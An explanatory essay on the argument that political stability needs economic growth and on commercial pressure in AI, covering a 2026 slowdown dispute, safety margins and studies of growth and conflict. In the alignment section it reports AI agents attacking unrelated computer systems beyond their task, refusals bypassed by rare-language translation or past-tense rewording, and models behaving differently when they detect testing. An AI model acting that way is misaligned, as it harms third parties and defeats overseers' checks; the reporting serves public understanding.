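# Commercial pressure, AI safety, and the claim that a stable society needs continued innovation

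## The two claims and what they mean by growth, stability and safety

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they compete for customers, investors and staff. Much of the argument over how to govern AI is about whether slower development would make it safer, and what everyone else would lose from a slowdown. In September 2026 that argument became a public dispute between the industry and the US president. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the rate at which AI models improve. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed the idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). President Donald Trump rejected it the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he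 told reporters (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He had also been warning Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose", his term for the data centres that run AI, according to *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (Roytburg, 2026).

The dispute rests on two claims. The growth claim is that a society stays politically stable only while its economy grows, that growth now depends on AI, and that AI innovation must therefore continue. The safety claim is that companies competing for growth release powerful AI systems faster than they can make them safe.

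The growth claim comes from more than one source. Altman argued in *Growth and Government*, a March 2013 blog post that predates OpenAI, that democracy stops working without economic growth and that "growth provides long-term stability". Trump's Golden Goose contains something like the premise about AI. Amodei (2026), who works in the industry, states the safety claim plainly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, meaning competition in which each rival cuts safety because the others do.

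Altman is a source for the growth claim and also supports the slowdown. These positions are consistent, because a society could need growth while its AI companies move too fast. The two claims conflict only if "must continue" means "must continue as fast as the companies can manage", and whether it means that depends a good deal on what "growth" refers to.

### Growth of what?

Economic growth here means the yearly rise in a whole economy's output per person. The "per person" matters. If output rises by 2% in a year and the population also rises by 2%, the economy is larger and the average resident has gained nothing. (Altman's post charts total output, which goes up with the population.)

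A company's revenue can grow without the economy growing. If a customer cancels a subscription to one AI service and buys a rival's at the same price, the rival's revenue rises but the country's output stays the same.

Growth can also mean improvement in what a model can do, which is what AI researchers usually mean by progress. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, covers the progress of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. In about a year, the coding tasks that agents could reliably complete went from ones that take a human programmer under 10 minutes to some that take about half an hour. The length of these tasks roughly tripled, while no country's output per person grew that much over the same year.

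These quantities do affect one another. Abler models attract customers, and customers who get more done with them may raise national output. But each of those links is a factual claim that somebody has to establish, and an argument can skip them all by changing the meaning of "growth" halfway through:

> Society needs growth. Releasing this model means growth. So this company must release the model this quarter.

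In the opening sentence, "growth" means output per person over decades, but in the next it means one company's sales. For the conclusion to follow, the company would have to show that the model will raise output per person and that releasing it three months later would lose that gain rather than delay it. Even then, someone would have to weigh the gain against any harm that three more months of testing might have prevented.

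Altman's post contains a milder version of the same slide. Altman begins with the start-up wisdom that more sales will fix any problem, and says growth matters to a young company because it justifies a high valuation, lets the company attract good people and pay them in shares, cushions mistakes and eases internal tensions. Altman then extends the lesson to "most systems", including the US government, but only the last two benefits plausibly carry over to a country. The slide does limited damage to the post's case, because Altman also gives a separate argument about voters that doesn't depend on start-ups.

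People can make the same mistake in the other direction if they take Berkowitz's summary of the companies' new position, "safety over growth", to mean that the four executives had chosen safety over prosperity. Amodei asked for slower growth in the abilities of models, but in the same essay he expects AI to "greatly accelerate economic growth rates".

### Stability of what?

Political stability is the persistence of a political order without violent conflict or institutional collapse. By that definition, a country can have serious political problems and still be stable. Altman's evidence of trouble in 2013 was that Congress kept failing to agree on a budget, which may be an early symptom of instability but falls short of it.

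Financial stability concerns whether people can keep borrowing, lending and trading through markets and banks without a crash or a panic. Talk of an AI slowdown affected markets almost at once. Roytburg reports that on 14 September shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers fell more than 3% as investors considered that the leading companies might deliberately slow down, which would also slow the vast building programme that keeps chipmakers busy. Meta and Alphabet rose the same day, and cybersecurity firms such as CrowdStrike rose by 15% or more. Investors were changing their bets, which is well short of a financial crisis and even further from a constitutional one, although a severe enough crash can lead to political trouble.

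People who worry about the most extreme risks from AI have a third thing in mind, existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Either an existential catastrophe or a political collapse can happen without the other. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be as politically stable as possible, but it would also be an existential catastrophe because humanity would have lost its prospects for good. A revolution in one mid-sized country, by contrast, destroys the political order there without threatening the survival of the species.

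The claims that AI-driven growth keeps society stable and that it endangers stability may therefore both be right, because the first is about elections and budgets over the next twenty years and the second is about extinction.

### Frontier models and their builders

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A model at the frontier one year is ordinary a year or two later, even though the model itself has not changed.

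Developers build these models with deep learning. They start with a very large network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths (the "weights") are adjustable numbers. They run huge quantities of text, images and other data through the network, and whenever its output misses the target, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Further training then shapes how the model responds to people. Because no programmer writes the rules that the finished model follows, developers find out much of what it can do only after they have trained it.

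Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Few organisations can afford this. According to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) together build most of the American frontier models. The four leaders who spoke out on 12 September run these three companies and Google DeepMind. The main foreign competitors are Chinese, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Of the AI models that the research organisation Epoch AI classed as notable in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China.

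The expense also helps explain the companies' behaviour. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has investors who want a return and rivals who may release something better next month. Commercial pressure is the push from rivals, investors and customers to release sooner, earn more or spend less on work that does not obviously sell, which often includes safety work.

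### Alignment and safety testing

Alignment is the tendency of an AI model to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. It is separate from ability, so a very capable model can be badly aligned. Amodei relies on this distinction when he discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. The damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could have done catastrophic harm.

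Training does not align a model by default, because the goal that developers can write down mathematically captures only part of what they want. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model trained to predict the next word in a text, when its developer wanted a product that gives accurate and helpful answers. Developers therefore add further training to make the model refuse harmful requests, and they monitor how people use it. Neither measure is fully reliable. Researchers have got past a model's refusals by translating the request into a language that was rare in the training data, or simply by rewording it in the past tense.

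Developers run safety tests to try to find such failures before their customers do. They check whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. They also study how it tends to behave when left to work alone, and try to break its safeguards. Passing these tests is limited evidence of safety, because models are increasingly able to tell a test from real use, and one that behaves well in a test may behave differently afterwards.

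### The safety margin

A bridge with a posted limit of 20 tonnes will not collapse under a lorry of 21. Its engineers will have satisfied themselves that it can carry far more, say 60 tonnes, and the extra 40 are there for the overloaded lorry, the rust and the mistake in somebody's arithmetic. An AI developer's safety margin is the gap between what it has shown its safeguards can handle and what its system could do at worst:

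safety margin = demonstrated strength of the safeguards − worst the system could do

The safeguards correspond to the bridge and the system's worst behaviour to the heaviest load. If 50-tonne lorries start to cross, the margin falls from 40 tonnes to 10, even though the bridge is unchanged. In the same way, a developer can spend more on safety every year and still lose margin if its models' abilities rise faster than its safeguards improve. This is the reasoning behind pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier models improve without halting their development. Amodei wants to slow the rise in abilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

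The margin can also shrink when a developer tests less, because the definition counts only what the developer has shown. A company that halves its testing may have safeguards just as strong as before, but it can no longer justify trusting them with as much, just as an engineer who skips the inspection cannot vouch for the 60 tonnes.

An AI system's safety margin is harder to measure than a bridge's, whose load and strength can both be given in tonnes. Systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical threshold for reliability, but Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. Developers often know neither of the two numbers needed to calculate the margin. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could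 not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Some users also deliberately look for weak points in AI systems, which lorry drivers rarely do with bridges. Claims that safety margins are shrinking are therefore inferred from indirect signs such as testing times, incidents and spending, and are only as reliable as those signs.

### Externalities and zero-sum situations

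The people harmed by too thin a margin may not be the ones who chose it. Economists use the word externality for a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is left out of its price. Bengio and colleagues use the example of AI-made sexual images of people who never consented to them. The company that sells the image generator gets its fee and the buyer gets the picture, but the person in the picture, who had no part in the sale, is badly harmed. A company that weighs only its own costs and revenues will spend less on preventing such harm than society would want, even if its managers have no bad intentions.

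Externalities can also be benefits. If a model helps scientists find a treatment, patients may gain far more than the model's developer could charge. Advocates of rapid innovation can therefore fairly reply that the market undervalues what AI companies create as well as what they put at risk.

A situation is zero-sum when one party can gain only what another loses, as when two departments split a fixed budget. The idea appears on both sides of the dispute. Market shares always add up to 100%, so an AI company that delays a release can lose share to a rival even in a year when both companies' revenues rise. This is part of why companies hesitate to slow down alone. In saying "whoever wins AI, wins," Trump also treats the contest between the United States and China as a race with one prize.

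In the growth claim, "zero-sum" describes a whole society whose economy has stopped growing. Altman writes that when the total is fixed, if things improve for one voter, "it has to come at the expense of things getting worse for you". On this view, growth matters to politics because it lets a government give to one group without taking from another.

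## The argument that a stable society needs growth

Altman's *Growth and Government* contains every step of the growth claim except the one about AI:

1. People judge their lives by how fast they are improving more than by how good they already are.
2. Without growth, one group can improve its position only at another group's expense.
3. Politics breaks down when every gain is somebody else's loss.
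4. Technology is the main lasting source of growth.
5. So innovation must continue.

Altman explains the point about improvement with a comparison from physics: people can feel acceleration but not velocity. He would much rather live in the present than in 1950, but he thinks people stop noticing such advantages once they are used to them, a tendency psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Voters do notice whether this year is better than last year.

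The step from there to conflict is arithmetic. Suppose that two groups of equal and unchanging size share an output of 100, half each.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| After a year of 3% growth | 52 | 51 | 103 |
| After a year of no growth | 52 | 48 | 100 |

With growth, a government has 3 extra units to hand out and can please both groups, even if it pleases A more. Without growth, A's extra 2 have to come out of B's 50, so B's voters have good reason to oppose whatever A's voters want. Altman expects this to end in "lots of fighting and everyone feeling screwed". He thinks autocracies probably suffer less from this problem until there is a revolution.

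Growth makes it possible for both groups to gain, but doesn't guarantee it. In the growing economy, A could rise to 55 while B fell to 48. Something like this seems to have happened in the United States, according to Altman's figures. Between 1984 and 2009, the median net worth of American households headed by someone under 35 fell by 68%, while that of households headed by someone over 65 rose by 42%. Altman takes this as evidence of a lack of real growth, but on his own trendline the economy grew throughout those years.

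Altman cites budget disputes as signs that American politics was already breaking down. By his count, the US government went about 200 years without a shutdown, then had one in 1976, several more over the next decade or so, and three in the 1990s. This is weak evidence for his theory. Federal agencies mostly kept working through funding lapses until 1980, and they began to close because Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti advised that year that the law required it. Altman also cites the 21 stopgap measures that Congress passed before it settled the 2001 budget, but those came in late 2000, at the end of one of the longest booms in American history.

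In the post, Altman says that land and natural resources drove America's early growth. Once the country had used these up, technological progress took over, until the atomic bomb made people afraid of it. In his account, computers and the internet kept advancing quickly while most other industries slowed. Altman doesn't count output propped up by borrowing as real growth. He wants growth "where we do more with less", and looks for it in energy, healthcare, transport, food and defence. He doesn't list AI, and the idea that growth must now come from AI was added later.

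### Friedman, Thiel and Andreessen

The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman had already made a more careful case in his book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). In *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, a lecture based on the book, Friedman (2006) points out that higher incomes in poor countries mean longer lives and fewer infant deaths, but that those gains have mostly run out by the time a country reaches about a third of the American standard of living. The Portuguese, for example, had about half the income of Americans and lived just as long. If rich countries still need growth, they must need it for some other reason. Friedman argues that growth makes people more tolerant, more willing to give others a chance, more generous to those left behind and more attached to democracy.

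Friedman starts from the idea that people judge how well they live by two comparisons, one with what they and their families have known in the past and one with the people around them. Everyone can come out ahead in the first comparison, but not in the second. He then supposes that the two kinds of success are substitutes, so people who are living better than before care less about getting ahead of their neighbours. Growth therefore makes people less resistant to letting others rise, whereas in a flat economy they can get ahead only relative to others.

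Friedman cites ample evidence that people make both comparisons, but says that treating them as substitutes is "simply an assumption", which may not satisfy a sceptic. Wilkinson admired the book's scholarship but complained of its "theoretical fragility" in a review that shares the book's title, *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*.

Friedman also differs from Altman in being mainly concerned with how open a society is. His thesis bears on political stability only where intolerance goes far enough to damage institutions. A country can become less tolerant without becoming unstable in the sense used here. Friedman describes the American immigration laws of the 1920s as the most restrictive and discriminatory the country had ever had, and the constitutional order survived them.

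Friedman counts growth only when most people share in it. Over the five years to 2004, American output grew by 2.6% a year after inflation, but the median income did not keep up with prices, so for his purposes the economy stagnated. Spence (2015), in *Why inclusive growth is stable growth*, likewise rests the case for widely shared growth ultimately on politics rather than economics. Friedman's theory also led him to expect that China would become significantly more liberal and democratic within the lifetimes of his audience if living standards there kept rising. China has since become far richer without becoming more liberal or democratic, although his deadline has not passed.

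Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, is one of the people Altman thanks for contributing ideas to the post. Thiel had made the political point in a 2011 essay for National Review. The Dish's *Have We Reached The End Of Progress?* (2011) reprinted the key passage, in which Thiel writes that "in a world without growth, we can expect a loser for every winner". He adds, as Altman does not, that the losers will suspect the winners of running a racket and so will distrust even people who got rich honestly.

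Thiel's main concern is that the slowdown has already happened. His most literal evidence, in *The End of the Future*, is that ships, trains, cars and planes got faster for centuries, until airlines retired the supersonic Concorde in 2003. He also argues, in a passage quoted in Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel*, that progress in technology ought to make people richer, so if people are not getting much richer, technology has perhaps not progressed much. This inference is shaky because Friedman's figures show that most incomes can fall behind while output rises, in which case flat pay reflects who got the gains and not a shortage of inventions. The University of Washington's *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) rejects the diagnosis altogether, arguing that the internet and AI are reshaping whole economies and that the real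 trouble lies in institutions and incentives.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) makes the strongest version of the argument. Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, writes that "societies, like sharks, grow or die". He argues that stagnation leads to zero-sum thinking, then to internal fighting, collapse and "ultimately death". He is also the only one of the four to make speed a principle. He calls himself an accelerationist, meaning he thinks people should deliberately push technological development forward so that each advance brings the next one sooner. Friedman, by contrast, would reject any growth policy that undermined fairness or democracy, because he wanted growth for their sake.

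### Getting used to growth

If people get used to a level of income, they may also get used to a rate of growth. Someone whose pay has risen by 3% every year for twenty years is disappointed by 2%. If so, steady growth won't keep people content for long, and people who had lived with flat incomes for generations wouldn't feel deprived by them. Altman's first premise holds only if people adapt to levels of income but not to rates of growth, and he gives no reason to think so.

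In Friedman's account, a constant growth rate is enough to keep people feeling better off, because they compare their lives with a past they remember, such as the house they grew up in. If output per person grows by 2% a year and everyone shares in it, people are about 80% richer than their parents were at the same age thirty years earlier. Their children will be richer than them by the same proportion if the growth rate holds.

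People can also make personal progress in a flat economy. For example, an economy could have equal numbers of young, middle-aged and older workers, with the three groups earning 20, 30 and 50, for a total of 100. As the years pass, the young move up to the middle group's pay and the middle-aged move up to the older group's, while the oldest retire and newcomers start at the bottom. Total earnings stay at 100, but everyone who keeps working gets two large raises. However, people in such an economy can't, on average, live better than their parents did at the same age. Friedman thinks people care a great deal about that. If he is right, a narrower form of the premise still holds, which is that people need to see progress between generations, and most of them can see it only if the economy grows.

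### Goods whose value lies in rank

Fred Hirsch, a British economist, raised a different difficulty in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Growth can supply more food, clothing and washing machines to everyone, but some goods are valuable because most people don't have them. Hirsch called these positional goods, and they include a house on an empty stretch of coast, a degree from a selective university, and a job managing other people. If everybody gets a degree, employers start to ask for a better one, and each graduate has studied for years without getting ahead.

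In the table, group A has 52 of 103 units after a year of 3% growth, and group B has 51. B is richer than before, but its share has fallen from 50% to 49.5%. If the groups are bidding for the same few houses by the sea, B's extra unit won't help it.

Hirsch thought that growth makes this competition worse. Once people have enough mass-produced goods, they spend more of their income on goods whose supply can't be increased, and they compete harder for them. Friedman assumed something close to the opposite, that people who are getting richer care less about rank, and much of the disagreement between him and Hirsch is over this question of psychology.

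Some of Altman's own remarks favour Hirsch. In a 2017 talk at Google, transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Winding Path of Progress*, he said that people are "extremely sensitive" to how they are doing relative to their neighbours, and described a friend who had never been unhappy until she could watch on Instagram as celebrities flew around in private jets. Growth won't cure that kind of unhappiness, because it may make the celebrities richer too.

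Defenders of growth can answer that policy causes much of the scarcity that looks natural. The Argument's *How scarcity politics eats liberalism* uses the example of housing in Massachusetts, where the supply of homes has lagged behind population growth. Newcomers there do compete with residents for the same homes, and in one poll 47.2% of residents agreed that migrants were taking affordable housing that should go to Americans first. Local governments could make that competition less zero-sum by allowing more construction. This is a good reply for housing in general, but it is much weaker for homes on an empty beach, because building more of them would crowd the beach.

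Universities are harder to classify. In UnHerd's *Peter Thiel on the dangers of progress* (2022), Thiel blames stagnation for the bitterness of academic politics, in which growing numbers of students compete for a shrinking number of paid posts. A follower of Hirsch would say this happens when a society gets rich enough to educate far more people than it has professorships for. Both could be partly right, since faster growth might fund more posts but can't make every scholar eminent.

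### Peace without growth

The zero-sum premise holds for output but not for welfare. Suppose luck gives one group 70 and the other 30 each year, and neither knows in advance which it will get. Each averages 50 in the long run but has some very bad years. If they agree to split the total every year, both get a steady 50. Output hasn't grown, but both are better off, because losing 20 when you have 50 hurts more than gaining 20 helps. Unemployment insurance and public healthcare work in a similar way. Redistribution can also keep the peace when it gives the poorer group a reason to accept the existing order and takes less from the richer group than a revolt would.

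Altman has never treated growth as a complete substitute for such arrangements. In the 2013 post, he warns against legislating to narrow the gap between rich and poor because he thinks it would hurt growth, but he supports a safety net and expects technology to make it more necessary. In *American Equity*, a later proposal, he suggests giving everyone a direct share in the country's growth so that people have a reason to accept faster change.

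The defenders' best reply is that insurance provides its benefit only once. After the groups have agreed to pool their luck, neither can expect further gains, so voters who want improvement will still be disappointed. The agreement also becomes harder to keep once one group learns that it is likely to keep winning. The economist Wim Naudé makes a broader objection to degrowth, the movement for deliberately shrinking rich economies. He argues that in such an economy redistribution replaces production as the basis of economic life, which creates a zero-sum society.

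Some zero-sum societies have lasted a very long time, though. The Argument describes the work of George Foster, an anthropologist who lived in a Mexican village in the late 1950s and compared it with peasant societies elsewhere. Their farming and crafts had barely changed for centuries. The villagers believed that there was a limited amount of every good thing, and Foster thought they were usually almost right. They kept the peace by discouraging anyone from getting ahead, and families with a surplus spent it on fireworks, food and music for their neighbours. A society without growth can therefore be stable, but the villagers maintained that stability by holding back ambitious people, which is closer to Friedman's fear of a closed society than to Altman's fear of collapse.

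Few people in a modern democracy would want to live that way, and the American economist Herman Daly thought they wouldn't have to. In *Steady-State Economics* (1977) he described an economy that maintains a constant population and a constant stock of physical goods, using as little material and energy as possible. Knowledge and the quality of goods could keep improving, which Daly called development rather than growth. He also wanted a minimum and a maximum income, because a government that can't promise everyone more in the future has to decide what distribution is fair now.

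Daly believed that growth in the use of materials must end at some point, because the economy is part of a planet that does not grow. If he was right, a society that must use more materials each year to stay peaceful has a defect that will eventually destroy it. The sensible response would be to end that dependence, but the growth argument does not explain how.

Part of this dispute disappears once each side specifies what is growing. Daly's limit applies to materials and energy. Altman's "more with less" and Andreessen's hope of making ever more from ever fewer inputs are about output, which can rise while the use of materials falls. If statisticians count better medicine and software as output, Daly's steady state could record some economic growth, and its citizens could see their lives improve. The two sides still disagree about how far such growth can go. Naudé also doubts that an economy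 without growth would invent the technologies it would need to deal with its environmental problems.

Thiel's objection is historical. The Club of Rome, whose 1972 book *The Limits to Growth* argued for slowing growth, hoped that slower growth would make the world more equal. In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* (2026), he says the opposite happened, since inequality in the United States rose far more during the stagnation than between 1945 and 1968. He is careful to call this a correlation. The US record is also a poor test of Daly's scheme, because the country never adopted an income ceiling or tried to stop its economy from growing.

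Thiel's point does support a warning about the transition to zero growth. Governments ran deficits and students took out loans because they expected growth to make repayment easier. When the growth doesn't come, somebody has to break a promise, and people fight over who it will be. Thiel told UnHerd that "we don't know how to make a zero-growth society work", which is a more modest claim than Andreessen's and easier to defend. It gives a rich democracy a good reason not to rush into zero growth.

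### Some growth or the fastest growth

The premise about technology has the firmest support of the four. Andreessen counts only three sources of growth: population, natural resources and technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking, he says, and resources are limited, so only technology can keep growth going forever. Economists usually argue for the premise differently. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, so a country that only adds machines eventually stops growing. Better technology keeps output per worker rising. Growth from education is limited too. The Harvard Salient's interviewer pointed out to Thiel that the share of Americans who had been to college rose from 14% in 1970 to nearly 40%. Another rise in the same proportion would take it past 100%.

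An economy can still grow for decades without much innovation of its own. South Korea, one of Friedman's main examples, went from extreme poverty to about a third of the American standard of living in roughly 25 years, largely by adopting methods invented elsewhere. Most of the world's people live in places that could do more of this, and their growth depends more on the spread of existing technology than on new inventions.

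Even for the richest countries, the premises support only the conclusion that innovation must continue at some rate. With evenly shared growth of 1% a year, people would be about 35% richer than their parents were at the same age, and with 3% they would be about 140% richer. Both groups would have made progress on Friedman's measure, and the argument from stability does not show that the smaller gain would lead to social conflict.

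Altman thinks growth can be too slow. He writes that politics turns zero-sum even with "very little growth", and describes American government as dysfunctional at a time when trend growth had fallen from just under 5% to just under 2%. He points out that over 35 years, an economy growing at 5% becomes more than five times as large, while one growing at 2% only doubles. But he doesn't say how much growth is enough, or why 2% would be too little.

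Friedman's better argument for faster growth is that tolerance and democracy are externalities of growth, so a market left to itself will produce less growth than society should want, just as it produces too much pollution. By the same reasoning, the unpriced harms of growth are a reason to slow it down, and only an estimate of both the benefits and the harms can show which are larger. Daniel Susskind, in an essay for the IMF (2024), says that political leaders and economists stopped looking for the harms. Growth seemed to offer an escape from social conflict, and people came to believe that it did little or no harm.

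Fast growth can also cause conflict. The Harvard Salient's interviewer asked Thiel about the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter's view that innovation destroys old businesses as it creates new ones, and that those it threatens will turn against capitalism. Thiel didn't dispute this. He replied that technology is no cure-all and that some of it is dangerous. He described his claim as a negative one, that many problems get worse in a zero-sum society. Someone who believes this can want steady growth and still worry about a sudden burst of it without contradicting themselves.

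Andreessen wants AI to develop as fast as possible, but his reason has little to do with stability. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and war. Whether that is true doesn't depend on whether societies need growth to stay stable.

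## What the evidence says about growth and political stability

The claim that political stability depends on the speed of growth implies that a country whose output per person rises by 1% a year is in more political danger than one growing by 3%, and that moving from 3% to 5% makes a country safer still. Most research on growth and politics instead measures what happens when incomes suddenly fall. One country can grow by 1% a year for decades without a bad year, while another averages 3% with a crash in the middle. Research on crashes may explain the second country's troubles, but it has little bearing on whether slow growth endangers the first.

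### Rain and civil war in Africa

Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, studied how income affects civil war. Wars wreck economies, so poverty and war would appear together even if poverty never caused a war. Looking at growth in the year before the fighting doesn't solve this, because businesses stop investing when they see a war coming. The researchers therefore used rainfall, which affects growth but has nothing to do with politics. Farmers irrigate only 1% of the cropland in the median African country, so a dry year makes the whole country poorer, and fighting can't cause a drought. Economists call an outside cause used this way an instrumental variable.

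"Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict" covered 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. It counted a civil conflict in any year when fighting between a government and an organised opponent killed at least 25 people, which happened in 27% of cases. The paper first estimated how rainfall affected growth, and found that 10% more rain than the year before added about half a percentage point. It then took only the part of growth that rainfall could explain and compared it with the conflicts that followed. A fall of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of conflict in the next year by more than 12 points, or nearly half of the average risk. Democracies and richer countries in the region were no better protected.

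Miguel and colleagues think the main reason is that armed groups can more easily recruit young men who have no work, especially where the state is too weak to stop them. But their estimate is very imprecise. By the usual calculation, a five-point fall in growth could raise the risk of conflict by anywhere from about 2 to about 24 percentage points, and that range is itself unreliable because rainfall explains only a little of the variation in growth. When they compared growth and conflict directly, without using rainfall, they found no statistically significant link.

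Ciccone (2011), in a comment on *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, objected to how the paper measured rain. It used the change from one year to the next, but rainfall tends to return to normal. If a country gets 1,300 millimetres of rain in a very wet year and its usual 1,000 in the next, rainfall has dropped by 23% without any drought. When Ciccone used the amount of rain instead of the change, conflict was not significantly more likely after a dry year. The original result came from an odd pattern in which conflict was more common two years after unusually wet weather. In data that ran to 2009, he found no robust link between rain and conflict.

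Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that Ciccone had tested the effect of rain on war and left out income. When they used his measure of rain to estimate the effect of income growth on war, a five-point fall in growth still raised the risk by 9 or 10 points, although the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also found that rain no longer predicted growth in the region after 1999, possibly because other industries had grown. If rain had stopped affecting growth, the lack of a link between rain and war in those years is only weak evidence about whether income affects war.

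They conceded that their finding does not hold in every dataset and specification. A separate replication, *If there is a stable relationship between climate change and civil war*, reproduced the 2004 result but found it sensitive to the data source. In a later paper, *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict*, Ciccone went further and argued that temporary falls in income lower the risk of civil conflict.

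The estimate for the whole region is therefore unsettled. Studies of smaller areas give better support to the general idea that economic decline leads to conflict. Miguel and Satyanath cite research linking bad economic news to rebel recruitment in Burundi, riots in India and land invasions in Brazil. They also cite work on Colombia by Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas, which found that violence rose in coffee-growing districts when the price of coffee fell, as the theory predicts, but rose in oil-producing districts when the price of oil went up. Higher income can encourage fighting if armed groups can seize it.

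In the 2004 study, Miguel and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of good and bad shocks. This helps the growth claim, because a very good year may lower the risk of war about as much as a very bad year raises it. But their main calculation compares each country with its own average and trend. It is designed to remove any lasting difference between fast-growing and slow-growing countries, so it can't show whether a higher long-run growth rate makes a country safer. The method also doesn't work for industrialised countries, where rain has no reliable effect on income.

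### Elections after a financial crisis

The most thorough evidence for rich democracies comes from *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015), which covers 827 elections in 20 countries between 1870 and 2014. It compares politics after recessions that came with a banking crisis to politics after recessions that did not. Its analysis of extremist parties starts in 1919, and it counts populists such as the UK Independence Party as "far right" along with fascists, so a far-right vote is not always a vote against the constitution.

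Far-right parties won about 6% of the vote on average in the five years before a financial crisis and about 10% in the five years after. After allowing for growth and inflation, Funke and colleagues put the typical rise at about 30%, which would take a party from 10% of the vote to 13%. The table gives their approximate estimates of how much the far-right vote had risen five years after each kind of downturn began.

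| Kind of downturn | 1919–2014 | 1919–1938 | 1950–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession with a financial crisis | 33% | 38% | 36% |
| Ordinary recession | 8% | 22% | 9% |
| Severe downturn without a financial crisis | 12% | 26% | 29% |

Ordinary recessions helped the far right much less than financial crises did, except between the wars. After 1950, the five-year effect of an ordinary recession was too small to distinguish from zero. Funke and colleagues also conclude that severe downturns without a banking crisis are less disruptive than financial crises, but the evidence for this is weaker. Such downturns are rare, and the 29% estimate in the last column is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or could exceed that of a financial crisis.

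After financial crises, the number of general strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations also more than doubled, from about 1.2 to just under 3 per country each year. In the period after 1950, governing parties lost about four percentage points of the vote. Most of these effects faded within ten years, and in most cases the democratic order survived them. Democracy collapsed in Germany, however, where the Nazis won 18.3% of the vote in 1930 and over 40% in March 1933.

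Funke and colleagues suggest several reasons why banking crises are different. Voters may see an oil shock as bad luck but a banking crisis as the fault of bankers and politicians. Governments also tend to rescue the banks, which voters hate, and creditors and debtors fight over who should bear the losses. If these explanations are right, much of the anger is about blame and fairness, and a higher growth rate would not necessarily prevent it.

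Some evidence concerns slow growth itself, so it is more relevant to the growth claim. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) cites work by Hans Peter Grüner and Markus Brückner that links low growth in rich countries to more votes for extremist parties. However, Brückner and Grüner concluded that extreme parties were unlikely to win majorities in these countries unless growth dropped extremely sharply.

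A defender of the growth claim could also argue that growth cushions a country against shocks. If a shock takes five points off the growth rate, a country that was growing by 6% still grows by 1%, while one growing by 1% shrinks by 4%. This is a good reason to prefer faster growth, other things being equal. But it protects best against ordinary recessions, which do the least political damage. Schularick and Alan Taylor showed in earlier research that financial crises often follow years of rapid lending, so a government that pursues fast growth by encouraging borrowing may make these more dangerous downturns more likely.

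### Growing up with growth

*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) tested the step in Altman's argument that leads from a stagnant economy to zero-sum thinking. The researchers surveyed about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023. Respondents said how far they agreed with four statements, including that when one income group becomes wealthier, this usually comes at the expense of others. The researchers combined the answers into a score, which averaged a little over 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

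To study the effect of growth, they used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries one question of this kind. For about 91,000 people, they compared each person's answer with how fast output per person had grown in their country during their first 20 years. They compared people of different ages in the same country and adjusted for anything that affected everyone born in the same year. People who had grown up during faster growth were less zero-sum in their thinking. Chinoy and colleagues found a similar pattern across generations of Americans when they looked at income growth among the poorer half of the population.

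Of the studies here, this one comes closest to comparing slow growth with fast growth, and the result goes in the direction Altman would expect. But the effect is small. Chinoy and colleagues' slope implies that an extra percentage point of growth every year for 20 years, enough to make a country about 22% richer, lowers the score by only about 0.4 points on the 100-point scale. Growth in childhood may also coincide with other changes, such as the end of a war, that affect how people see the world.

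In the American survey, rising above one's parents went with a much larger difference. Each step up on a five-step scale of family income was associated with a score about 2 points lower. However, the scale runs from "far below average" to "far above average", so it measures a family's rank, which growth cannot raise for everyone.

People whose families had fallen in rank were not significantly more zero-sum in their thinking than others, and Chinoy and colleagues don't know why. If this asymmetry reflects cause and effect, a country might reduce zero-sum thinking without growth by having more families move up and down in rank, because those who rose would become less zero-sum without those who fell becoming more so.

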